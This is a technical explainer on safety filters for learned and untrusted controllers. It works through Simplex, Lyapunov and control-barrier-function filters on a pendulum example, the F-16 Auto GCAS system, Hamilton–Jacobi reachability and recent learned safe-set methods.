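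Goel and colleagues prove that the policy rarely stops in the training environment and that, before it stops in the new one, it costs little more than the expert. If each environment provides n runs, then with 95% confidence both the chance of stopping in training and the extra cost, as a share of the maximum possible cost, are at most

6√(42 ln|Π| / n),

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. With a million candidates, getting this bound down to 10% takes about 2.1 million runs from each environment. The length of the task does not appear in the formula. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but Goel and colleagues show that the rate at which it shrinks with n is close to the best possible.

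The method needs recordings of an expert acting in the new environment, so it cannot be used to prepare for a change that nobody has recorded. The basic theorem also assumes that the expert follows the same policy in the old and new environments. That assumption fails if a driver brakes earlier on ice but the recorded state does not include the ice. Goel and colleagues extend the method to experts whose behavior differs between environments, with guarantees that weaken as the difference grows.

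More importantly, the theorem counts only the cost before the policy stops. Goel and colleagues give the example of a car safely pulling over in a blizzard, but the theorem would also hold for a car that stops in a fast lane and is hit a second later. Stopping is safe only if the machine can come to rest without entering the failure set and can then remain at rest. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot do this in the air, and an upright pendulum falls as soon as its controller stops acting.

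The right response on the road depends on what is ahead. In April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road it could not cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. Stopping before the water is the sensible response in that case. An earlier filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerned cars that stopped for school buses but set off again while the buses' lights were still flashing. For freeway construction zones, Waymo's software now slows the car when it detects that it may be in one, and the company has made more remote assistance possible.

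### What a limit on the robot's own states can prevent

A controller can restrict a machine to states it can safely stay in, or to states that resemble its training data. This works only when the machine's own actions can avoid or undo the shift.

Changing the arm's starting pose reduced π0's success rate to 6.6%. If nothing is in the way, a conventional controller can move the arm to its usual starting pose before the policy takes over. The controller can also keep the arm from drifting into unfamiliar poses later.

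Limiting the arm's pose cannot correct a displaced external camera, dimmer lighting or an unusually worded instruction. The arm can be in a familiar pose while the camera image is unlike anything in the training data. A controller could check the image too, but if the image is unfamiliar from the first step, there may be no action that leads back to familiar images. A wrist camera is a partial exception because the arm can move it.

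Delayed or noisy actions change the dynamics f. A limit can still prevent a collision if the designer has allowed for the worst case. For example, if the car's brakes respond one second late, it travels another 20 m at 20 m/s before slowing down, so it has to brake at 40 m instead of 60 m. Faulty position readings are harder to handle because the limit depends on them. In the strongest version of one test by Chen and colleagues, the reported position of the robot's hand had a typical error of 5 cm along each axis. A controller that relied on such readings could allow a movement that took the hand outside the permitted region.

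A limit on position can keep Waymo's cars away from a construction zone whose location is known in advance, as with the planned closures in Phoenix. The ban on freeway driving is a broader limit on position. If a closure is not on the map, the car has to recognize it before any limit can apply. Failure to recognize construction zones is one of the two explanations in Waymo's recall report.

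## A Lyapunov function guarding an untrusted controller

A machine can be kept within a limited set of states even if nobody knows where its controller will fail. In the 1990s, Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, in which an unverified controller runs the machine and a simple, verified one takes over before the machine leaves a region from which it can recover. Sha and colleagues designed this for software upgrades, but the same argument applies to a neural network that outputs wrong actions outside its training data.

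### Upgrades without a shutdown

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could halt production. The standard protection against computer faults was to run several copies of a program and use the majority output. This doesn't help with design errors, which all the copies share, and it makes upgrades awkward. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

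Simplex lets two controllers choose different actions as long as both meet the same basic requirements. Sha and colleagues apply these requirements to the state of the plant (the machine under control), not to what happens inside either controller.

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha argued that reliability depends less on how much the redundant components differ than on having one simple, reliable component for the critical functions. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a doctoral thesis under Sha, describes the result as a system with the safety of one algorithm and the features of the other.

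### The switching rule

Simplex is a safety filter, as described in the first section, whose replacement action comes from a backup controller. Let R be a region outside the failure set that the machine's state never leaves if it starts inside and the backup controller is running. In the version in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, the machine carries out the untrusted controller's action if the predicted next state is in R, and the backup's action otherwise.

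If the machine starts in R, it stays there, because any action that passes the check leads to a state in R, and so does the backup's action, by the definition of R. This holds however the untrusted controller chooses its actions. The controller could be a neural network, a person or a random number generator, and engineers can replace it without redoing the proof.

The guarantee covers only safety. A bad enough policy would keep triggering the backup, so the machine would never finish its task. *Run Time Assurance* therefore recommends that such filters supplement, rather than replace, some confidence in the main controller. It also advises against them where a simple controller could do the whole task, because a filter adds cost and parts that can fail.

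### Computing a region for a pendulum

To use the rule, a designer has to find R. A Lyapunov function for the machine under its backup controller provides one. Take a pendulum that a motor balances upright, with

x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = x₁ + u.

Here x₁ is the angle from upright in radians, x₂ is its rate of change, u is the motor's torque, and primes are time derivatives. The units make both coefficients in the second equation equal to 1, so one unit of time is about 0.32 seconds for a weight one metre from the pivot. The equation uses the angle in place of its sine, which overstates gravity's torque by about 4% at 0.5 radians.

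The angle must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the motor can supply a torque between −1 and 1. The backup controller is u = −2x₁ − 2x₂. Under it, x₂' = −x₁ − 2x₂, so the coefficients of the closed loop form the matrix

A = [0, 1; −1, −2],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Let V = xᵀPx, where P is the symmetric matrix [p, q; q, r]. V then changes at the rate xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x. Setting AᵀP + PA = −I, which is called the Lyapunov equation, makes this rate −x₁² − x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the upright equilibrium. Matching the entries on both sides gives three equations:

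- −2q = −1, so q = 0.5.
- 2q − 4r = −1, so r = 0.5.
- p − 2q − r = 0, so p = 1.5.

The Lyapunov function is therefore

V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + 0.5x₂².

Every sublevel set of V is an ellipse that the pendulum cannot leave under the backup controller, as long as the motor can supply the required torque. Rewriting V as x₁² + 0.5(x₁ + x₂)² gives the largest usable ellipse.

V is at least x₁² because of its first term, so it is at least 0.25 at the angle limit, where x₁² = 0.25. The ellipse V ≤ 0.25 therefore stays within that limit. The backup's torque is −2(x₁ + x₂), which reaches the motor's limit when x₁ + x₂ is 0.5 or −0.5. The second term of V is then 0.125, so the torque is guaranteed to stay within the motor's limit only if V ≤ 0.125. This is the stricter condition, so R is the set of states with V ≤ 0.125.

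At (0.2, 0), a tilt of about 11° with no motion, V is 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.06, so the state is inside R. At (0.3, 0), a tilt of about 17°, V is 0.135 and the state is outside, although the backup would still recover from there using a torque of at most 0.6. R is an ellipse for convenience. The largest region in which some controller could keep this pendulum has a different shape and about three times the area of R.

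Suppose the pendulum starts at (0.2, 0) and an untrusted controller pushes it outwards with u = 1, while the filter checks the controller's action every 0.1 time units. The first push moves the pendulum to about (0.206, 0.120), where V is 0.096, so the filter allows it. A second push would raise V to 0.159, so the backup applies a torque of −0.65 instead. The angle keeps growing briefly because the pendulum is still moving outwards, but V falls immediately.

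The designer also has to decide when to return control to the untrusted controller. Returning it as soon as one of that controller's actions passes the check may make the machine jerk back and forth between the two controllers. A common alternative is to keep the backup in control until the state is well inside R. *Run Time Assurance* calls such a filter latched. The wait is short only if the backup converges quickly, and *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) considers controllers without timely convergence unsuitable for Simplex. For the pendulum, V limits the wait, because x₁² + x₂² is always at least V/1.71 and so V at least halves every 1.2 time units.

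### An F-16 that pulls up by itself

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and the Air Force began using it on F-16s in late 2014. Its design resembles Simplex, with the pilot as the untrusted controller.

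The backup is a single maneuver in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if this maneuver began now, using navigation data and a model of the aircraft's performance. It compares the path with a digital terrain map. The maneuver starts when the predicted path, with a safety buffer, meets the ground. It ends as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain, and the pilot can override it at any time.

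The computer has to predict the whole maneuver because a fast aircraft needs a lot of height to recover. At 400 knots, a 5g pull bends the flight path into an arc with a radius of roughly a kilometre. Pulling out of a 45° dive then takes about 300 m of height, and each second of rolling before the pull takes about 145 m more. The height needed for the pull grows with the square of the speed, as the car's stopping distance does.

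*Run Time Assurance* describes a rescue in May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The automatic recovery system rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, while AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the current total may be higher. Both organizations helped develop the system, and each save is a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is hard to doubt when the pilot was unconscious in a dive. The counts don't include crashes the system failed to prevent, but AFRL estimates that it can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind. Air & Space Forces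 Magazine reports that test pilots flew for 141 hours and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the Air Force adopted the system.

More air forces are adopting it. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two types of jet. In December 2026, Israel's defense ministry signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

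### Keeping pilots from switching it off

Pulling up earlier would reduce the risk of hitting the ground but would interrupt low flying, which is part of a fighter pilot's job. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off. The developers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third.

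The developers needed to measure whether an activation came too early. They defined the time available as the time left until a recovery maneuver, if started then, would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety. From the results, the developers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds. With less time available than that, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so an activation shouldn't bother the pilot.

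The pendulum's filter guarantees safety from every state in R whatever the main controller does. By design, Auto GCAS does not provide that guarantee in several situations. Pilots can switch it off, or choose a mode for very low flying that has smaller buffers and gives less protection. It does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. *Run Time Assurance* describes the ranking of requirements as critical to pilots' acceptance of the system.

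Some of these compromises would also matter for a learned policy. A robot's operator may disable a filter that keeps stopping the robot for no visible reason. Giving the policy itself an off switch is less useful, since the filter no longer protects a policy that can disable it.

### Checking recoverability by simulation

Auto GCAS never computes a region like the pendulum's ellipse. It checks one state at a time by predicting what the backup would do from there. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, applied this approach to learned policies. The method assumes that the designer knows some set of states, perhaps a very small one, in which the backup can keep the machine safe forever. At each step:

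1. The filter predicts the state that the learned policy's action would lead to.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated machine reaches the known set without first entering a forbidden state, the real machine carries out the learned policy's action.
4. If the simulated machine enters a forbidden state or runs out of steps, the real machine carries out the backup's action.

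The machine has to start in the known set. The filter passes an action only after finding a safe backup path from the next state. If the next action fails the check, the backup can follow that path. The computation per step grows in proportion to N. If the computer runs out of time, the filter can safely reject the action because the previous path is still available.

With the ellipse V ≤ 0.125 as the known set, this method accepts the state (0.3, 0), which the direct check rejects. The simulated pendulum enters the ellipse after about 0.11 time units. The backup recovers from every state where x₁ and x₁ + x₂ both lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Under the backup, x₁ + x₂ shrinks steadily towards zero, so the torque never exceeds its starting value. x₁ always moves towards the current value of x₁ + x₂, so it also stays between −0.5 and 0.5. This region has 1.8 times the area of the ellipse, and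 the method accepts every state in it when simulating 1.2 time units ahead.

The known set can be as simple as the states where the machine is at rest. For a walking robot, Bastani suggests standing upright. A backup that could only hold the robot still would never let it walk, so the backup also has a recovery policy, which brings a moving robot to a stop. For a car, this may just mean braking hard. For a walking robot, reinforcement learning can train the recovery policy, starting from states that the main policy reaches.

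The recovery policy doesn't have to be verified, even if it is a neural network. If it fails in some state, the simulation shows the failure and the filter rejects the action that would have led there. A poor recovery policy makes the filter intervene more often but does not make the machine less safe. Standing upright is an unstable equilibrium, so even a tiny disturbance would topple a robot that held its motors fixed. Bastani therefore adds a feedback controller that balances the robot near that position.

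Simulation can handle machines for which computing a region in advance would take too long. Bastani notes that the computation needed to check every state beforehand can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and that including obstacle positions adds many more variables. A filter that simulates from the current state can use the obstacles the car's sensors detect at that moment.

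The disadvantages appear while the machine is running. *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (2025) points out that longer simulations take more computation, and that no formula describes how the set of accepted states depends on the backup and the horizon. Longer predictions are also more sensitive to errors in the model. A designer can therefore combine the methods by computing a modest region in advance, as with the ellipse, and simulating only the path into it.

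### The model, the measurements and the time to switch

Simplex, Auto GCAS and model predictive shielding all rely on a model of the machine. A small error in the model need not matter, because V falls at a definite rate under the backup. If an unknown force adds at most 0.19 to x₂', about a fifth of the motor's maximum, V still cannot rise at the edge of the pendulum's ellipse. *Run Time Assurance* describes filters that allow for such disturbances by requiring every check to hold for the worst force within a stated range.

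A larger change can make the backup useless. If a worn motor supplies only 40% of the commanded torque, the closed loop becomes x₂' = 0.2x₁ − 0.8x₂, and a tilted pendulum slowly falls over even with the backup running. V calculated from the original model would still classify (0.2, 0) as safe. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that the original architecture handles software failures but may not work after physical damage changes the dynamics. They propose a more robust version for both kinds of failure.

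A filter also needs correct measurements. If the pendulum's sensor reads 0.05 radians too low, the filter will treat a pendulum at 0.3 as if it were at 0.25, where V is only 0.094. If the sensor reads 0.1 too high, the backup will settle at −0.2 instead of upright. On the F-16, a wrong estimate of which way is up could turn the rescue maneuver into a dive, so Auto GCAS monitors its subsystems and stops protecting the pilot when one fails. Accurate estimates are harder to get when a policy works from camera images, because an unfamiliar image that causes the policy to fail may also cause errors in the filter's state estimate.

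Switching also takes time. Suppose 0.1 time units pass between measuring the pendulum's state and the backup taking over, and the untrusted controller could apply full torque in the meantime. A filter that checks only the measured state would then have to switch at a V of about 0.06 instead of 0.125, which halves the area in which the untrusted controller may act. The state (0.2, 0) would be at the edge of this smaller area. If the delay varies, the designer has to allow for the longest one.

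Finally, someone has to specify the failure set. For the pendulum it is a limit on one angle, and for Auto GCAS it is the ground on a digital map. That map doesn't include other aircraft, so the developers built a separate system for mid-air collisions, which chooses among nine maneuvers. A combined version then had to dodge other aircraft without hitting the ground. Each new hazard needs its own description and a backup that works alongside the others. A robot that clears a table could break a glass, spill soup on a laptop or throw away a letter, and nobody has a formula for the states in which it has done one of these things.

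## Computing the largest control-invariant set

The ellipse V ≤ 0.125 from the previous section leaves out about two thirds of the states from which the pendulum's motor could still keep the angle within its limit. A filter that uses the ellipse therefore overrides the policy more often than necessary. The largest control-invariant set, or viability kernel, contains every state from which failure is avoidable. Researchers have known how to compute it since at least 1972, but the computation needed to find it exactly grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

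### Deleting the states that cannot stay

Bertsekas studied a recursion that works from the outside in:

1. Start with X₀, the set of all states outside the failure set.
2. Delete every state in Xₖ from which no allowed action leads back into Xₖ. The remaining states form Xₖ₊₁.
3. Repeat until a round deletes nothing.

After k rounds, the remaining states are those from which the controller can avoid failure for at least k steps. Once a round deletes nothing, every remaining state has an action that leads to a remaining state, so the set is control-invariant. It is also the largest such set, because every state in any other safe control-invariant set has an action that leads back into that set, so no round deletes it.

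A toy car is d cells from a wall, where d is between 0 and 6, and has a speed v of 0 to 3 cells per step. In each step it moves v cells forward, and then its speed changes by at most 1. The table gives the smallest distance that the recursion still accepts at each speed.

| Speed | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

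The computation starts with 28 states. The first round deletes the six in which the car hits the wall on its next move. The second deletes three more and the third deletes one. The fourth changes nothing, so 18 states remain.

Bertsekas also allowed for disturbances. The recursion then keeps a state only if a single action works for every disturbance within the given bounds. If wind can push the moving toy car one extra cell per step, the distances it needs to stop from speeds 1, 2 and 3 rise from 1, 3 and 6 cells to 2, 5 and 9, which makes speed 3 unsafe everywhere on this road.

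The recursion always ends if the number of states is finite. With infinitely many states and actions, it can give the wrong answer. Suppose in some state the controller has to pick a whole number n, and the system then fails after exactly n steps. No round deletes that state, because the controller can always pick an n large enough to last one more round, but every choice eventually leads to failure. Bertsekas gave a one-variable example of the same effect. He also proved that it cannot happen if, for instance, the dynamics are continuous and the sets of safe states, actions and disturbances are closed and bounded.

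Stopping early is also risky, because after two rounds the toy car's set still contains the state with speed 3 and distance 5, from which a crash is certain. *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets* (2022) compares this recursion with one that starts with a small control-invariant set and keeps adding states from which some action leads into the set. For the toy car, it could start with the states at rest, then add those at speed 1, and so on. Every intermediate set is control-invariant, so a designer can stop at any time and still have a safe set, though it may be small.

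The inside-out version may never reach the largest set. If it starts from states at rest, it finds only states from which the machine can stop, so it would miss those from which a fixed-wing aircraft could circle safely forever but not stop.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The recursion on sets only determines whether a state is safe. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability also determines by how much. It uses a margin l(s), which is positive outside the failure set, negative inside it and zero at its edge. For the toy car, l can be the distance d. The value function V(s) is the smallest margin that the system will ever have, starting from s, if the controller acts as well as possible. (This V is unrelated to the Lyapunov function of the previous section.) It satisfies

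V(s) = min{l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}.

V(s) is the smallest margin from state s onward under the best actions. It equals the smaller of the current margin and the value of V after the best next action. If V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable, and the states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the largest control-invariant set. *Safety with Agency* (2025) uses the equation for V to build a safety filter for people driving race cars, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies it to the latent states of a learned world model.

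For the toy car, V = d − v(v + 1)/2. At distance 4 and speed 2, V is 1, so a car that brakes immediately stops one cell from the wall. A program can compute V without this formula by setting V equal to l everywhere and then repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. After k rounds, the states with V ≥ 0 are the set Xₖ from before.

In continuous time, the recursion becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) traces the theory to differential games, in which two players steer the same system. Here the controller acts to keep the margin large, and a disturbance within known bounds acts to make it small.

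### The pendulum's largest set

The previous section's pendulum, x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = x₁ + u with |u| ≤ 1 and |x₁| ≤ 0.5, is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose it is moving to the right, so x₂ > 0.

1. The best way to stop it before 0.5 is full torque to the left, u = −1, which gives x₂' = x₁ − 1.
2. Under that torque, the quantity (1 − x₁)² − x₂² stays constant, because its rate of change is −2(1 − x₁)x₂ − 2x₂(x₁ − 1) = 0.
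3. In the borderline case, the pendulum comes to rest exactly at x₁ = 0.5. The quantity is then 0.5² − 0² = 0.25.

For x₂ > 0, the edge of the set is therefore the curve where

h = (1 − x₁)² − x₂² − 0.25

is zero, and states with h ≥ 0 are recoverable. For x₂ < 0, the same formula holds with 1 + x₁ in place of 1 − x₁.

No larger set would work. For any allowed torque u, h' = −2x₂(1 + u), which is never positive while the pendulum moves right, so a negative h stays negative during that motion. Since h is at least zero whenever the pendulum is at rest within the limits, a pendulum moving right with negative h cannot stop within them. If h is zero or more, full torque to the left (u = −1) keeps h constant until the pendulum stops at or before 0.5. A torque of −x₁ then holds the pendulum there.

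In the upright position, x₁ = 0, the pendulum can recover from speeds up to √0.75, or about 0.87, but the ellipse allows only 0.5. The difference is larger away from upright. At x₁ = −0.5, the ellipse excludes every state, while the largest set allows the pendulum to move right at speeds up to 1.41 because it has the whole permitted range in which to slow down.

The same calculation gives the value function V when l is the distance from the nearer angle limit. A pendulum that passes upright at speed 0.8 can stop at an angle of 0.4, so V is 0.1. At speed 0.9, it can't stop before 0.56 even with full torque, so V is −0.06.

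### A filter that acts gradually

A filter could use the set as Simplex does, allowing any action until the state reaches the edge and then applying full torque. A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual by limiting how fast h may fall. With the simplest choice, h' ≥ −h, the pendulum's filter requires −2x₂(1 + u) ≥ −h, or

u ≤ −1 + h/(2x₂).

In the upright position at speed 0.3, h is 0.66 and the filter allows torques up to 0.1, so the policy may still push slightly in the direction of motion. At speed 0.8, h is 0.11 and the torque must be −0.93 or lower. Below a speed of about 0.18, the filter allows every torque the motor can supply.

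Suppose a faulty policy always outputs u = 1. The filter lets the pendulum move right but slows it more and more as it nears 0.5. The torque settles at −0.5, the value needed to hold the pendulum at that angle.

Tightening the condition from h' ≥ −h to h' ≥ 0 would require full torque whenever x₂ > 0. The designer can also loosen it to h' ≥ −10h. The filter would then allow torques up to −0.31 at speed 0.8, but would have to brake harder later.

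For a machine with several motors, the filter must decide how to change all their commands at once. Ames and colleagues pose this as an optimization. Let the state change at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f(x) now stands for the motion without control and g(x)u for the effect of the action. If the policy asks for k(x), the filter applies the u that solves

minimize ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

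The left side of the constraint is h', so the filter makes the smallest change to the action that keeps h from falling too fast. The constraint is linear in u and the objective is quadratic, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times per second. The pendulum has one motor, so its filter applies the smaller of k(x) and −1 + h/(2x₂) when x₂ > 0.

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) combines such a filter with a control Lyapunov function in adaptive cruise control. A car should reach the driver's chosen speed but must keep its distance from a slower car ahead. The program treats the distance as a hard constraint and the speed as a soft one, which it can violate for a penalty. The car therefore drives below the chosen speed when the two conflict.

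The method depends on a suitable h. The obvious choice for the pendulum, h = 0.5 − x₁, fails because its derivative, h' = −x₂, does not contain u. A designer might instead allow speeds up to 2(0.5 − x₁), so that the pendulum must slow down near the limit. This rule allows a speed of 1 in the upright position, but the filter would then need a torque of −2, twice what the motor can supply. The h from the largest set avoids this because −1 + h/(2x₂) is never below −1 while h is at least zero.

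Even when the largest set is known, there may be no smooth h that follows its edge. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) points out that the edge can have corners. The pendulum's set has two, at (−0.5, 1.41) and (0.5, −1.41). They don't cause a problem, because the pendulum is moving away from the nearby limit at both corners and the filter can use a separate formula for each direction of motion. In a more complicated system, the designer may have to settle for a smaller set with a smooth edge.

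### Disturbances and wrong models

Along the curved edge of the pendulum's largest set, only full torque keeps the pendulum safe, so the set leaves no margin for error. Suppose the motor supplies only 80% of its rated torque. When the pendulum is upright and moving at speed 0.8, h is 0.11 and the filter classifies the state as safe. But with a torque of −0.8, the pendulum passes the limit at a speed of 0.3.

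Ames and colleagues show that a barrier-function filter can correct small excursions. If noise or a modelling error pushes the state just outside the set, h becomes negative, and the condition h' ≥ −α(h) forces h to rise until the state is back inside. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to systems whose equations differ from the model. But the filter can correct an excursion only if some available action can raise h. Outside the pendulum's largest set, no available torque can raise h while the pendulum is moving towards the limit.

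The designer can keep some torque in reserve by computing the set for a torque of 0.8 instead of 1. For x₂ > 0, the edge then satisfies (0.8 − x₁)² − x₂² = 0.09, and the highest recoverable speed at upright falls from 0.87 to 0.74. The remaining 20% of the torque can bring the pendulum back if it leaves the set. The same set applies to a full-strength motor that must resist an unknown force of up to 0.2. The ellipse withstands almost as large a force, 0.19, but restricts the policy more, allowing a speed of only 0.5 at upright instead of 0.74.

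### Why grids stop working after a few variables

Few machines have equations that anyone can solve by hand. The standard numerical method divides the state space into a grid and computes V in every cell. With 100 points per variable, the pendulum needs only 10,000 cells, but a system with six state variables needs 10¹². At four bytes per cell, V alone would fill 4 terabytes, and every round of the recursion would have to try several actions in each cell. A robot arm with six joints has twelve state variables, a position and a speed for each joint, and would need 10²⁴ cells.

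*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five variables. Faster hardware helps, and *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor. But each extra variable still multiplies the number of cells by 100 on a grid like the one above.

One alternative is to train a neural network to represent V. DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) trains the network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at sampled points, so it needs no grid. The result is only approximate, and if the network overestimates V in some region, the filter will treat irrecoverable states there as safe.

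### A learned backup that nearly fills the set

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid computing the set in advance. Like Bastani's model predictive shielding, their method accepts the states from which a backup policy can safely reach a small certified region. The main policy has more freedom if the backup succeeds from more states, so they use reinforcement learning to train the backup to do that. The reward for a training run is βᴺ if the backup safely reaches the region after N steps, where β is slightly less than 1, and zero if it fails first.

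As in Bastani's method, the guarantee holds even if the learned backup has errors. The filter applies the barrier condition at a series of points along the backup's simulated path and changes the main policy's action as little as possible.

In one simulated task, a vehicle had to stay within 1.8 m of the lane centre while following a path that weaved up to 2.5 m to either side. The typical sideways distance from the path was 0.97 m with a hand-designed backup and 0.53 m with the learned backup. Neither version left the lane in 10,000 test runs. Bastani's method kept the vehicle in the lane in 97.8% of runs. Yun and colleagues attribute those failures to the test holding each action fixed until the next decision.

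With a longer simulation horizon, the learned backup's set covered 98.18% of the largest control-invariant set, which was computed by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The comparison used a single cross-section, at a speed of 5 m/s, and the system had only three state variables.

No such reference exists for their other task, in which a simulated drone with ten state variables was given a vertical loop to follow. The top of the loop was half a metre above a ceiling the drone was not allowed to cross. The learned backup recovered from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. It is unknown how many of the remaining 16% were recoverable at all. The drone stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 test flights, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds.

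When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from the drone policy after training, no flight was safe. When they trained a policy without the filter and added it afterwards, every flight was safe, but the drone tracked the loop 41–45% less accurately. All these results assume the dynamics are known exactly.

### A learned set that is almost invariant

In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) directly learned the boundary of a safe set for a robot arm. For each training example, they fixed a pose and a direction of motion and searched for the highest speed from which the arm could stop within 45 steps without colliding. They then trained a neural network to predict this speed. The safe set contains the states in which the arm's speed is below the predicted speed minus a safety margin.

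Generating 600,000 training examples for four moving joints (eight state variables) took about 10 hours on a 32-core machine. Generating 1.2 million examples for five joints took about 72 hours.

Lunardi and colleagues then sampled 100,000 states near the edge of each set and searched for actions that would satisfy the condition for control invariance. The search failed for 0.91% of the states in the four-joint set and 0.72% in the five-joint set. It is less likely to fail for states deep inside the set, and some failures may come from the search method rather than the set. But a set is control-invariant only if every state in it has a suitable action, so even a few exceptions invalidate the proof. They can also matter in practice if the task keeps the arm near the edge. If each of 100 steps had an independent 0.91% chance of reaching a bad state, about 60% of runs would reach one.

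Making the learned set smaller does not by itself restore invariance. For example, the toy car's state with distance 6 and speed 3 belongs to the largest control-invariant set, but the set containing only that state is not invariant, because the car leaves it on the next step.

Lunardi and colleagues therefore defined weaker versions of the requirement, in which the arm may leave the set for a limited number of steps as long as it avoids failure and can return. With the weakest version, the search failed for only 0.02% of the sampled states in the four-joint set and 0.071% in the five-joint set. Their controllers need only these weaker properties and stop the arm if they can no longer find a safe plan.

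In 400 simulated reaching tasks, the best of these controllers failed less than 2% of the time when the safety margin was above 30%. A more cautious controller, which had to end every plan with a complete stop, never failed. However, its movements were over 30% worse than the optimum on a measure that combines distance from the target with effort, compared with 15–18% for the controllers that used the learned set. When the researchers changed the masses of the simulated arm's links without updating the controllers, failures increased with the size of the change.

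### Certified sets with more than 50 variables

In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) certify a control-invariant set with a simple shape instead of looking for the largest one. They choose a polytope, a region with flat faces, in advance and train a neural network controller to keep the system inside it.

For most machines, a box is not control-invariant. A box that limits the pendulum's angle and speed separately has a corner where the angle is at its limit and the pendulum is still moving outwards. No torque can change the pendulum's speed instantly, so it leaves the box. Adding a limit on x₁ + x₂ cuts off the corner. The pendulum's backup controller keeps it inside one such polytope, the region where x₁ and x₁ + x₂ both lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

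To prove that a set is invariant, it is enough to show that the system never moves outwards at any point on any of its faces. Harapanahalli and Coogan check this by computing bounds on the controller's output and the system's motion that hold over an entire face. Testing many sample points would take too long in high dimensions and could miss one where the system moves outwards. Computing the bounds is fast enough to repeat at every training step, and training continues until all the faces pass.

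Their largest example is a line of 28 simulated vehicles that share one neural network controller. The system has 56 state variables, and an unknown disturbance changes each vehicle's acceleration by up to 10%. Setup and training took about 25 minutes in total. A grid over the same state space with 100 points per variable would have 10¹¹² cells.

However, the certified set can be very small. For a Segway model with three state variables, the method took 150 seconds, while another method, which tests sample points, took 2,758 seconds but certified a set with about 100 times the volume. The vehicles in the larger example also have simple dynamics, so that problem was easier than one would expect from the number of variables alone.

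### When the equations are unknown

All of these certificates rely on a model of the machine. Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, note that a filter only has to separate safe actions from unsafe ones in each state. For many machines, a linear inequality such as u ≤ −1 + h/(2x₂) is enough to do this. The researchers trained a neural network on observed transitions to predict this inequality, without using the machine's equations. One version samples states from a known control-invariant set, tries random actions and labels each action by whether the system is still in the set a moment later. Another version uses reinforcement learning and needs no such set.

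*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to learn the dynamics while the machine operates. This statistical model predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction, which is typically larger where there are few data. The filter allows the policy's action only if, given that uncertainty, the backup controller would very probably still return the machine to a known invariant set.

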